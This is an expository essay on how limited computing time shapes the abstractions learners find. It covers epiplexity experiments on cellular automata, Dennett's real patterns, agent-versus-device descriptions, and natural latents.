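Hashlife depends on exact repetition. In the noisy version of Life, each cell has one chance in a thousand of flipping after each step. Calculating the future of a 256-by-256 square 64 steps ahead takes about 2.4 million cell updates, so about 2,400 random flips affect the result, and a stored result would almost never be correct again. Similarly, the 10²⁷ molecules of air in an office practically never return to an earlier arrangement. A forecast of the air's temperature doesn't need the arrangement to repeat, because nearly all arrangements with the same temperature lead to the same forecast.

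## Do learners with limited compute find macro-level structure in practice?

Neural networks with limited compute learn shortcuts for predicting some cellular automata, and these shortcuts take more bits to describe than the automaton's rule. It is less clear whether the shortcuts involve gliders, because the evidence comes from training curves and not from inspecting the networks themselves. Most of this evidence comes from Finzi and colleagues, who measure how much structure a bounded observer (a predictor with a fixed compute limit) can extract from data.

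### Structure and noise under a time limit

Finzi and colleagues start from the two-part code and allow only programs that meet a time limit T. Within that limit, a program P has to be able to calculate the probability of any given string, and also to draw random strings with those probabilities. The best program P* minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where X is the data and 𝔼 is the average over all the forms the data might take. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*. The time-bounded entropy is the second term for P*, the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. It measures what the best model within the limit still cannot predict.

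For 1,000 fair coin tosses, the best program gives every sequence the same probability, so the epiplexity is a small constant and the time-bounded entropy is about 1,000 bits. For a string that alternates between 0 and 1, both numbers are small. High epiplexity requires data with many regularities, each of which saves more bits than it takes to describe. Suppose a rule for one more kind of glider collision adds 1,000 bits to the program and saves a hundredth of a bit per image. The rule saves as many bits as it adds after 100,000 images, and shortens the total description beyond that, so epiplexity usually grows with the amount of data.

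A looser time limit can never increase the total of the two numbers. Epiplexity alone can go up or down.

### Easy to generate, hard to recognise

Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. The output has a low Levin complexity (Kt): 128 bits for the seed, the length of the generator's code, and perhaps 30 bits for the running time. But Finzi and colleagues prove that to an observer limited to polynomial time, it looks almost entirely random. For a generator G with a k-bit seed and n bits of output,

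$$H_{\text{Poly}} > n - 2 - n\,\varepsilon(k), \qquad S_{\text{Poly}} \le c + n\,\varepsilon(k)$$

where H is the time-bounded entropy, S is the epiplexity and c is a constant. The number ε(k) is the largest advantage that any polynomial-time test has in telling the output from coin tosses. If ε is below one in a million, the time-bounded entropy in the example is more than 999,997 bits.

Kt and epiplexity both take account of computing time, but they differ greatly because Kt applies to one particular string, while epiplexity averages over all possible seeds. For Kt, the program may contain the seed, however hard the seed was to find. For epiplexity, the program has to assign probabilities without knowing which seed produced the data, though with unlimited time it could try all 2¹²⁸ of them. Kt therefore describes how hard it is to generate the data, not how hard it is to discern their pattern.

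The theorem applies only if secure pseudorandom generators exist. They do if one-way functions exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. On the same assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit as strings get longer, but the growth they guarantee is only proportional to the logarithm of the string's length. That is very little structure, so evidence for large amounts has to come from experiments.

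One of these experiments shows that predicting data can take a more complex program than generating it. The experiment runs rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells and hides up to five of the starting cells from the network. The network predicts the final row cell by cell, and each cell it has seen gives information about the hidden ones. With h hidden cells, the network's loss fell to h bits, the lowest possible value, but the compute this took grew exponentially with h. The measured epiplexity also rose with h, although the program that generated the data has no code for inferring hidden cells.

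### Reading program length from a training curve

Nobody can search through all programs that run within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead. They measure what a network has learned by counting the information it absorbed during training. Counting the bits in its weights would greatly overstate this, since a huge network that has seen only ten examples still has all its weights.

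The simpler of the two methods, prequential coding, uses the area between the training curve and the final loss as its estimate. Suppose a network trains on 10 million symbols, with an average loss of 0.5 bits per symbol during training and 0.4 bits at the end. The estimate is 10 million times 0.1, or a million bits. The area is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once. The method is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference need not be an upper bound.

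Requential coding is more rigorous than prequential estimation. A student network generates candidate samples for its own training, and a teacher network, trained on real data, selects which ones the student learns from. The code records only these selections, because replaying them reproduces the trained student exactly. Each selection takes roughly as many bits as the difference between the teacher's and the student's predictions. The prequential estimate is typically several times larger than the requential one, but both methods tend to rank datasets in the same order.

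Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) used the requential method in *Requential Coding* and found that larger networks need fewer bits to reach the same loss, even as the number of weights grows a hundredfold. They attribute this partly to the extra computation that larger networks use to unpack the code. Ordinary networks therefore seem to trade computing time for a shorter code, as the programs in the earlier examples do. The code also includes information that the network has since forgotten, so its length can overstate how much information the final network contains.

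*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) mildly criticises epiplexity for measuring the structure that is available in principle and leaving out what it takes to learn it. The criticism is fair to the definition, whose time limit covers running the best program but not finding it. It applies less to the estimates, where the "program" is a recipe for training a network and the student's training time counts towards the limit. Other follow-ups are more practical. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method of estimating epiplexity gives a signal that takes little compute and can be trained on directly, and *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proposes estimates that use the current loss in place of the final one.

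### Three rules that cost the same to simulate

In the main cellular automaton experiment, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, receives a row of 64 cells and predicts the row 48 steps later. The automaton has already run for 1,000 steps before each starting row, so short-lived patterns are gone. Finzi and colleagues trained networks with one to nine layers and estimated both quantities for a test set of 100 million cells.

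| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks random | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Moving patterns that collide | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour, so after 48 steps the original row has moved 48 places to the right. The networks learned this quickly. On rule 30 they made no progress, and on rule 54 they kept improving slowly as compute increased.

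All three rules fit in 8 bits, and simulating any of them takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates per row, so the computation needed to simulate them can't explain the difference. The difference must come from the shortcuts each rule allows, which is consistent with Israeli and Goldenfeld's failure to find any coarse version of rule 30.

But 3,072 updates take very little computation. The test set has about 1.6 million rows, so simulating all of them directly takes about 5 billion updates, or perhaps 50 billion elementary operations. The smallest network has about 3,000 weights, not counting those that encode its inputs, and uses about two operations per weight for each cell, so running it on the test set takes 600 billion operations. A simulator of a few lines therefore easily meets the time limit in the formal definition, and by that definition both rule 30 and rule 54 have low epiplexity and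 almost no time-bounded entropy. The measured values describe only what transformers learn with the usual training. Finzi and colleagues list the fixed architecture as a source of error and expect it to make little difference in most cases, but it makes a very large difference here.

The networks probably have enough total computing power but too few consecutive steps. A transformer's layers work one after another, and nine layers are few for 48 steps that each depend on the one before. In another of the experiments, a transformer predicted eight steps of rule 30 as well as possible, so the rule itself isn't the obstacle. If the networks do lack consecutive steps, "limited compute" in this experiment resembles a limit on circuit depth more than a limit on running time, which is what Kt and the speed priors penalise.

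### When does brute force take over?

Finzi and colleagues then let some networks compute for more consecutive steps. The networks had to predict the state of rule 54 after 64 steps. Some predicted the final row directly. Others first wrote out intermediate rows, in 2, 4, 8 or 16 stages, and the time and bits used for those rows counted against them. With 16 stages, each prediction had to cover only four steps of the rule.

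At small compute budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the 16-stage networks suddenly gave the shorter description, and both the total length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Networks with 2, 4 or 8 stages never beat the direct ones, probably because each of their predictions still had to cover at least eight steps.

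The drop probably marks the point where a network has enough compute to learn the short local rule and apply it repeatedly. Below that point, the best available program is longer, so limited compute favours fast models over compact ones. Chess is similar. A short program could play perfectly by searching every line of play, but it would take far too long. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, plays extremely well in seconds but has tens of millions of weights.

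Physicists make the same trade for practical reasons. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) report in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* that simulating one collision in a particle detector takes 1 to 10 seconds and that an analysis may need 10 billion of them, which is more than 300 years of computing even at one second each. Neural networks that skip tracking individual particles through the detector are 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. This speed-up is worth only 10 to 17 bits under Kt, but a laboratory with a deadline often needs it.

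In the rule 54 experiment, the 16-stage networks also received the intermediate rows as training targets, while the direct networks did not. Some of the 16-stage networks' advantage may therefore come from easier training instead of extra computation.

**Learners usually find more structure with more compute.** For text, images and video, Finzi and colleagues expect epiplexity to rise with compute at any realistic budget, because a larger budget lets a network use finer regularities. Their formula for text, derived from published scaling laws, implies that ten times as much compute gives about one and a half times as much epiplexity while compute is scarce. A very tight limit therefore leaves little room for structure of any kind. The program becomes short again only when the limit is loose enough for brute force.

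Natural data are far from that point. With the constants that Finzi and colleagues use for text, a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) have an epiplexity of about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, even for arbitrarily large networks. Hutter estimated the laws of physics at 20,000 bytes. A program that simulated those laws might produce the same text and be far shorter, but no physically possible observer could run it.

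Finzi and colleagues define emergence by comparing two time-bounded observers, one whose time limit grows much more slowly than the other's as the system gets larger. For a single step of the rule, their epiplexities may differ by no more than a fixed amount. For many steps, the epiplexity of the observer with the slower-growing time limit must exceed the other's by an amount that grows without bound.

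No one has proved whether the Game of Life meets this definition. Finzi and colleagues offer the rule 54 experiment as evidence that some system does, but they used only one grid size, which can't show that a gap keeps growing. The definition also refers only to program length, so a long collection of lookup tables could satisfy it as well as a catalogue of gliders.

### Has anyone found gliders inside the networks?

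Finzi and colleagues reason that a network without enough compute for brute force must learn to recognise gliders and predict their collisions, and that this explains why its loss falls while its code gets longer. They do not report looking for gliders in what the network learned. Their explanation is plausible for rule 54, which is known for its moving patterns, but any other useful shortcut that takes many bits to describe, such as a table for common blocks of cells, would produce the same curves.

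A more direct test would train a simple readout, often called a probe, to locate gliders from the network's internal activity. One could then alter that activity and see whether the predicted glider moves. Published work on the inside of such networks has mostly asked about the local rule:

- Gilpin (2018), in *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks*, trained networks on many randomly chosen automata. Simple rule tables led to layers with specialised roles, while complex ones led to shallower representations.
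- *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) hides the outcomes of some neighbourhood patterns throughout training. A wrong guess about a hidden outcome causes errors in visible cells from two steps later, which gives the network a way to infer the missing part of the rule.
- *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) gives two-layer transformers the early history of an automaton whose rule was not in their training data. It then compares their internal representations with a two-stage method for continuing that history.

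This work is relevant to how a network represents the micro-level model, but it does not establish what a network represents when it has to predict 64 steps at once.

One experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows a macro-level regularity directly in the model's output. The Lorenz equations describe a small chaotic system whose state traces a butterfly shape over time. A language model had to predict the state so far ahead that a small initial error would have grown about 10¹³ times. It did about equally well with and without the starting state, so it had not learned to follow individual paths. But 3,000 samples from the model reproduced the butterfly fairly well. The model had learned where the system spends its time, which is a coarse statistical law, though not an object like a glider.

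### Objects from prediction alone

Physicists had already found ways to detect gliders and similar objects automatically, without neural networks or a charge for time. Rupe and Crutchfield (2018), in *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures*, use only a record of the automaton's behaviour. Their method works as follows:

1. For each cell at each moment, collect its past lightcone, which consists of the cell itself and all earlier cells that could have influenced it.
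2. Group two past lightcones together if they give the same probabilities for everything the cell could influence later. Each group is a local causal state.
3. Label every cell at every moment with its state.
4. Look for regions where the labels repeat regularly in space and time. These are domains, the background of the pattern.
5. Count any small, lasting region that breaks the regularity as a coherent structure. Gliders are examples.

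The grouping in step 2 is the coarsest one that loses no information about what comes next. It resembles an exact coarse-graining in this respect, but it is local and allows probabilities.

*How local rules generate emergent structure in cellular automata* (Pita, 2026) describes the order behind the random-looking patterns of rule 18. In a domain of this rule, every other cell is white and the cells in between can be either colour. A black cell always turns white, and a white cell turns black only if exactly one of its neighbours is black. The two sets of cells therefore swap roles at each step, and the domain persists. Where two domains are out of step, the boundary between them behaves like a particle and wanders at random. Rule 30 looks much the same, but nobody has found a domain in it, and without domains there can be no particles of this kind.

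The results don't seem to depend much on the method. *A Physics-Based Approach to Unsupervised Discovery of Coherent Structures in Spatiotemporal Systems* (2017) reports strong empirical evidence that its domains exactly match those James Hanson and Crutchfield found earlier with different mathematics. The coherent structures also agree closely. Cosma Shalizi and colleagues developed a related filter that measures how much information about the past is needed to predict each cell's future. This amount is small in domains and larger in particles, so particles stand out. Rupe and Crutchfield object that such a filter helps people see structures but can't tell one type from another.

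This work weakens the idea that objects appear only because computation is limited. Step 2 sets no limit on computing time, but it does limit information, because each prediction uses one cell's past lightcone and not the present state of the cells around it. Objects can therefore be real regularities in the data whether or not a predictor needs them to save time. A predictor with enough time could still predict without them by applying the rule.

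Finding the states itself takes a lot of computation. In an elementary automaton, a past lightcone that goes back three steps contains 16 cells and has 65,536 possible contents. One that goes back five steps contains 36 cells and has about 69 billion, although many of these may never occur. A learner would have to group the contents approximately.

Pita tries to predict the structure from the rule table, without running the automaton. Two adjacent cells share two of their inputs. If a shared input affects both cells' next colours, the cells are coupled. Otherwise they change independently. Under rule 18, a black cell turns white whatever colour its neighbours are, so some inputs often have no effect. Under rule 30, changing a cell's left neighbour always changes the cell's next colour.

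For each of the 88 essentially different elementary rules, Pita counted the local arrangements in which coupling is impossible. The count had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how common lasting independent regions were when the rules ran. So a rule table contains a good deal of information about how much room there will be for domains, but this count doesn't identify the particles that move through them.

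## Does limited compute also favour describing things as agents?

Limited compute favours describing a person as an agent, with beliefs and goals, over tracking the person's particles. It gives less reason to prefer that description over a list of reflexes or habits. Predicting behaviour from a goal usually requires working out what would achieve the goal, which can take far more computing time than looking up a habit.

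The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known case for describing things as agents. In his intentional stance, we treat a thing as a rational agent and predict that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. In the physical stance, we instead predict its behaviour by applying the laws of physics to its parts.

### Bars made of dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks whether beliefs are real. He begins with six pictures, or frames, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed them all, alternating ten black dots with ten white dots along each row, starting with black, to make five black bars. It also added random noise, from very little in frame D to so much in frame F that the bars are invisible.

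A verbatim copy of a frame takes 900 bits, one per dot. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the verbatim copy, even if nobody ever finds that description. For frame D, one can describe the bars and list the few dots that don't fit. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so nine exceptions would take 90 bits. For frame F, listing the exceptions saves no bits.

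Frames A and C have 25% noise, or about 225 exceptions. Listing these one by one would take about 2,250 bits, far more than the verbatim copy. Identifying the whole set at once, as in the code for the biased coin, takes only about 725 bits. So the bars still count as a real pattern, but they save less than a fifth of the original length.

Dennett illustrates the role of computation with two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate much more. Dennett considers both patterns real, since both men get rich. Which pattern is better to use depends on how much errors matter and how much calculation one can do.

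Suppose Jones is wrong about 25% of the dots and Brown about 5%. Brown then saves about half a bit per dot compared with Jones. If Brown's method takes 1,000 extra steps per dot, a linear time penalty favours it only if the penalty is below about 0.0005 bits per step.

### Chess players and Martians

In principle, one can build a universal computer out of gliders and other patterns in the Game of Life, and run a chess program on it. Dennett cites an estimate of about 10¹³ cells for a self-reproducing pattern that contains such a computer. Someone who recognises the chess player can predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, which takes roughly 10¹⁸ updates.

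Dennett calls the scale of compression here "stupendous", but he is comparing computing times, whereas in the frames compression meant a shorter description. An agent description can take less computing time than its rival and still be longer.

Whether the agent description is longer than the micro-level one depends on the task. If the program has to reproduce every cell, adding a description of the chess player only lengthens it, as a catalogue of gliders would. If the program has to predict only the moves and isn't given the starting grid, a micro-level version has to specify the whole machine, including the chess program stored in it. The agent description can leave out the machine and may well be shorter. But Dennett's observer can see the grid, so the micro-level program needs only the 18-bit rule and some code for reading moves off the cells. The agent description's main advantage is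 then speed.

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that beliefs may exist only for observers with our limitations. He imagined Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict stock prices from the motions of particles, without ever needing to mention beliefs.

Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces Dennett's reply. In it, a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, and the Martians predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. Countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, and Dennett argues that Martians who don't notice this have missed an objective pattern.

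Dennett then imagines a prediction contest. Mrs Gardner answers the phone, learns that the caller will bring the boss home within the hour, and asks for a bottle of wine. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate much more, including how the car brakes at a junction five miles away and avoids a collision.

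The reply shows that the Martians could find the pattern, but not that they need it to make predictions. *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (Wallace, 2024) similarly argues that scientists who could predict people atom by atom would still lack an explanation if they didn't know that much simpler predictions were possible. But a simplicity prior doesn't favour explanations as such, so unless it also penalises computing time, it gives a Martian no reason to add people's beliefs to a physics program that already predicts everything.

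Paul Churchland, a philosopher who expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs, holds a view close to the Martians'. Champagne (2013) writes in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation* that Churchland wants a complete account however many millennia it takes, so it doesn't matter to him that explaining people by their beliefs saves effort. Champagne replies that every science leaves out detail, and that even astronomers don't record the full path and composition of each planet.

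### Is compression the right test?

In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), the philosopher Tyler Millhouse argues that practice in data science undermines Dennett's view of high-level models as compressed records of fine detail. Unpacking a compressed file recovers the original, but in the chess example nobody can recover the 10¹³ cells from the statement that something wants to win at chess.

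Millhouse also objects that compressibility ignores how much interpretation a pattern needs. The Santa Fe Institute gives the example of a dead salmon whose brain scan seemed to show a response linked to understanding other people's perspectives. Millhouse argues that the more complex the interpretation, the less real the pattern is likely to be. For the chess player in Life, the interpretation is the code that translates streams of gliders into moves. That code makes the agent description longer and slower to run.

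The criterion also leaves out processing time. Two sorting programs that always give the same answers produce the same record of inputs and outputs, even if one takes a thousand times longer. A compression test on that record can't distinguish the two programs. Adding the timings to the data might reveal the difference, but Dennett gives no rule for deciding which data to include.

James Ladyman and Don Ross include computing time in their definition of a real pattern. *Real patterns and indispensability*, by Suñé and Martínez, explains that the definition requires an encoding with less logical depth (Bennett's measure of computing time) than the verbatim record. Suñé and Martínez find this choice unusual and return to program length. They keep another of Ladyman and Ross's principles, that a pattern is real only if it is needed to reconstruct the data without loss. Taken literally, this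 principle would exclude the chess player, since the rule and the starting grid are enough to reconstruct the history.

More recent defences rely less on length alone. Wallace ties a pattern's reality to its usefulness, meaning how well theories that include it explain and predict. A small box of fluid contains about 10²⁴ atoms, so specifying its exact state takes about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers. Physicists can derive the fluid's equations from those for the atoms, but without the fluid's equations they could not, in practice, calculate many of its features. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, calls real patterns "computational" and mentions both shorter data and less processing. He also warns that the Game of Life is a special case, because gliders appear in only one kind of data, whereas scientists can usually detect a real object in several independent ways.

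Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, distinguishes how much detail a description loses, how accurately it predicts, and how much computation it takes to use. This seems the right way to divide the question. The case for describing things as agents is strong on computation, at least when the alternative is a physical description, and much weaker on the length of the description.

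### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two ways of explaining a system's behaviour. A device description maps what the system observes directly to what it does. An agent description specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it.

Both sides of the comparison are mixtures, which average over many candidates in the same way as the Solomonoff prior. If x is what the system observed and y is what it did, then

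$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

Here each d is a possible device, each u is a possible goal, and π_u gives the probabilities of the actions of an agent with that goal. The weights w are the prior probabilities. Before seeing any behaviour, Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices a probability of one half each. Bayes' rule then gives

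$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

The test case was a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to the type of cell in front of it and its own last move. With six cell types and four moves, a full table of reactions has 24 entries and takes 48 bits. Described as an agent, the triangle wants to reach one of the four balloons, and naming that balloon takes 2 bits. Both descriptions allow some departures from the expected move.

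| Behaviour of the triangle | Better description | Lead in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | 28 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 10 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 17 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | 25 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | Agent | 49 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 4 |

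A lead of 10 bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. The clumsy route to the blue balloon still looks like the work of an agent because that balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions. For the triangle that changes goals, Orseau and colleagues used a mixture that lets an agent occasionally switch goals. Without this switching, the device description would have led by 40 bits.

These results fit common sense, but they don't show that agent descriptions save computation. To predict an agent's moves, the program first has to calculate the best move from every position on the grid, and the comparison doesn't count this computation. Orseau and colleagues recognise the problem when they consider using a speed prior for devices. Devices would then be penalised for every step of computation, but agents would not be penalised for planning, so almost everything might look like an agent. They suggest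 doubling the penalty for the length of the goal. That would make agents less likely in general, but two equally long goals would still get the same penalty, even if one took a second to plan for and the other took a century.

Under the Solomonoff prior, the shortest description of a system as a device is longer than its shortest description as an agent by at most about the length of a planner. This is because a device description can include a planner and then state the goal, much as a LISP program can include a Java compiler. A prior that also penalises computing time weakens this guarantee, because the time spent running the planner would count against the device description.

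Later work has proposed other tests. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) builds on the same idea and tries it in environments more complex than small grids. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, and allows for agents at every level of competence. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with those of a rational agent that has beliefs and a goal. A system can pass that check even if predicting it from the goal takes more computation than predicting it from physics.

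*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. A narrower question can still have an objective answer, because each description's score is a matter of fact once we fix the data, the reference machine and the penalty for computing time.

### When does a planner pay for itself?

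A planner takes a goal and a model of the surroundings, considers possible actions, and picks the best one. Suppose a general-purpose planner takes 2,000 bits, and compare three systems. The numbers are invented, except for one from Dennett.

A thermostat can be described by a rule, "heat when the temperature is below the setting", which might take 30 bits, or by a goal, "keep the temperature near the setting", which might take 20. Both give the same predictions. The goal is 10 bits shorter, but it needs the 2,000-bit planner and a model of how heating affects the room. Even if the predictor already has a planner for other purposes, running it takes longer than comparing two numbers. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

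A moth that always flies towards the brightest light can be described as following a reflex or as an agent trying to reach a lamp. In open air, both descriptions predict the same flight. When a pane of glass stands in front of the lamp, with a gap to one side, the agent description predicts a detour through the gap, but the moth keeps hitting the glass. If the agent description gives the detour a probability of 90% each time, every collision adds at least 3.3 bits of error. After 100 collisions, its error is at least 330 bits, compared with about 15 bits for a reflex description that gives each collision a probability of 90%. The agent description is also longer and slower to compute.

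A typical chess position might allow 30 legal moves, so recording a move takes about 4.9 bits. Dennett remarks that someone using the intentional stance can usually rule out only about 90% of an opponent's legal moves. Picking one of the remaining three takes 1.6 bits, so describing the player as having a goal saves about 3.3 bits per move. If the rules of chess and a method for judging positions take another 8,000 bits, the whole agent description takes 10,000 bits, and the savings exceed its length after about 3,000 moves. A table of reactions to particular positions would save very little, because most positions after the opening never occur again.

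A goal is worth stating when the behaviour is flexible and the goal is short, as with the chess player. The thermostat's behaviour isn't flexible enough, and the moth doesn't adjust its behaviour to reach its supposed goal.

But the chess planner also takes time. If it looks four moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, it examines 30⁴ = 810,000 positions. At 1,000 steps each, one prediction takes about 8 × 10⁸ steps. Under Levin complexity (Kt), the computing time for all 3,000 predictions adds only about 41 bits. If the penalty is instead linear in time, the planner is worth running only if each step adds less than about 4 × 10⁻⁹ bits.

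The planner is still about a billion times faster than updating the cells in Life. A neural network trained to predict moves directly could be even faster. Suppose it predicts just as well, takes 8 million bits to describe, and needs 2 million steps per move. Its description would be 800 times as long as the agent description, but it would run about 400 times faster than the planner. At a charge of 10⁻⁹ bits per step, the network saves about 0.8 bits per move, which makes up for its longer description after roughly 10 million moves.

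A similar choice arises in Orseau and colleagues' example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Part of it is a network that plays well without searching ahead. They point out that the network's weights make a long and seemingly arbitrary list, whereas "it wants to win" is very short, which is a good argument for the agent description on length. But the weights may well be the better description on computing time, because finding equally good moves from the goal alone could require an enormous search. A predictor with limited computing time might therefore learn people's habits without a separate variable for their goals, and the same could happen in an AI's model of its human overseer.

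Describing agents by explicit goals is more efficient when many of them can share one planner. In the office example, the predictor needs to encode the 2,000-bit planner only once, then add a short goal for each person. It also has to work out what those goals are. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses for most animals, so an observer can assume one of these goals and infer the animal's beliefs from its actions. For a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are often uncertain, and many combinations may explain the same behaviour.

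Sometimes you can predict well from someone's goal with hardly any planning. Mrs Gardner's listener only has to assume that the caller is competent and will find some way to get home with a bottle, without working out a route or which shop sells wine. Predicting the images from a camera following the car would take much more planning, because they depend on which streets the driver takes.

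## What could make a machine's abstractions coincide with human ones?

A machine's abstractions could coincide with human ones for two reasons. The world may contain summaries that almost any good predictor ends up using, or the people who build the machine may make it write its world model in a language they can read. Penalising computing time guarantees neither. In the simulated ecosystem of algae and fungi, the best variables for forecasting with little computation were mostly mixtures that no biologist would recognise.

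The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth is the best-known advocate of the first reason. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts, because the environment's structure favours those concepts.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points to some evidence that different learners form similar abstractions. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. Researchers also find features inside neural networks that seem to match human concepts, and they can merge separately trained networks into one that works. But babies have similar brains, and many of these networks learn from text and pictures that people made, so the evidence doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from the world.

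### Natural latents

A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable Λ natural over two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

- mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, the first part gives no further information about the second;
- redundancy: each part on its own is enough to work out Λ.

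In symbols,

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) describes a small dataset that meets both conditions exactly. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words are then picked at random, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The topic is a natural latent because any single word reveals it and, once the topic is known, the first word doesn't help in guessing the others. The first word also meets the mediation condition, because it reveals the topic, but it isn't a natural latent, because the second word doesn't determine it.

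In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is approximately natural. Two distant chunks of the gas have the same temperature, so measuring either one is enough to determine it. Molecular motion is chaotic, so once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no further information about the other.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two parts, both models make the same predictions about those parts, and each has a latent variable that meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural.

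The proof starts from the fact that all the information the two parts share must pass through Bob's latent. If Alice can work out her latent from either part alone, it belongs to that shared information, so Bob's latent must determine it. In the other direction, Bob can use the whole of either part as his latent, since both choices meet the mediation condition. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each part alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition. If Bob's latent is natural too, the two latents determine each other, so they contain the same information.

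The theorem tolerates small errors. If Λ meets the mediation condition to within ε_med bits and each part determines Λ′ to within ε_red bits, then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin of unknown bias, tossed 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The bias meets the mediation condition exactly. Let Λ′ be whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The same side nearly always comes up more often in the second batch unless the coin is close to fair, so seeing the second batch leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

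Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a copy that is right 90% of the time. The two share about 0.53 bits of information, but neither determines anything about the other with certainty, so no variable meets both conditions. Larger parts can fix this. If each contains a hundred noisy copies of the toss, a majority vote recovers the toss almost perfectly from either part. The temperature of a gas works as a natural latent for the same reason, since even a small chunk of gas contains a huge number of molecules.

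### Where a compute limit would matter

The theorem contains no limit on computation, and it is compatible with a machine that models the world entirely in particles. A program that simulates the particles of a gas can use the exact microstate as its latent. The temperature is a function of the microstate, so the theorem holds even though the program has no variable for temperature. A glider's position is likewise a function of the cells on the grid.

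The theorem also puts no limit on how long it takes to compute Alice's latent from Bob's. But if Bob's model can generate examples quickly, one can compute Alice's latent quickly by having the model generate a possible first part given the value of Bob's latent, then working out Alice's latent from that part in the usual way. In the exact case this always gives the right answer, because every first part that is possible given Bob's latent has the same value of Alice's. Limiting Bob's computing time would help, since it rules out models that are slow to generate examples, but the method would still require someone to find Bob's latent inside the machine.

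Computing power also affects whether Alice and Bob agree on their predictions. A machine that can compute far more than a person will predict many things differently, and the theorem doesn't cover those predictions. It still applies to any two parts of the world on which their predictions match.

A commenter on Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* gives the concept of water as an example of the difficulty. Learning that water is H₂O changed people's predictions, yet we would like to say that they had the same concept before and after.

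Wentworth and Lorell do mention one limited resource, bandwidth. A natural latent is the smallest variable that meets the mediation condition. In the example with three words, the topic takes one bit and the first word takes two. They therefore expect a system to use natural latents often if it must pass information through a narrow channel to make its predictions. They don't prove this, but it is a more direct argument for natural latents than a limit on running time.

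### Ordering a drink without knowing its name

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* presents a version of the theorem that uses program lengths instead of probabilities. In its example, a customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. Both customer and bartender are ideal predictors that look for the shortest description of what they observe. If the bartender sorts drinks by alcohol content and the customer sorts them by colour, the customer may expect a blue drink and get a pink one.

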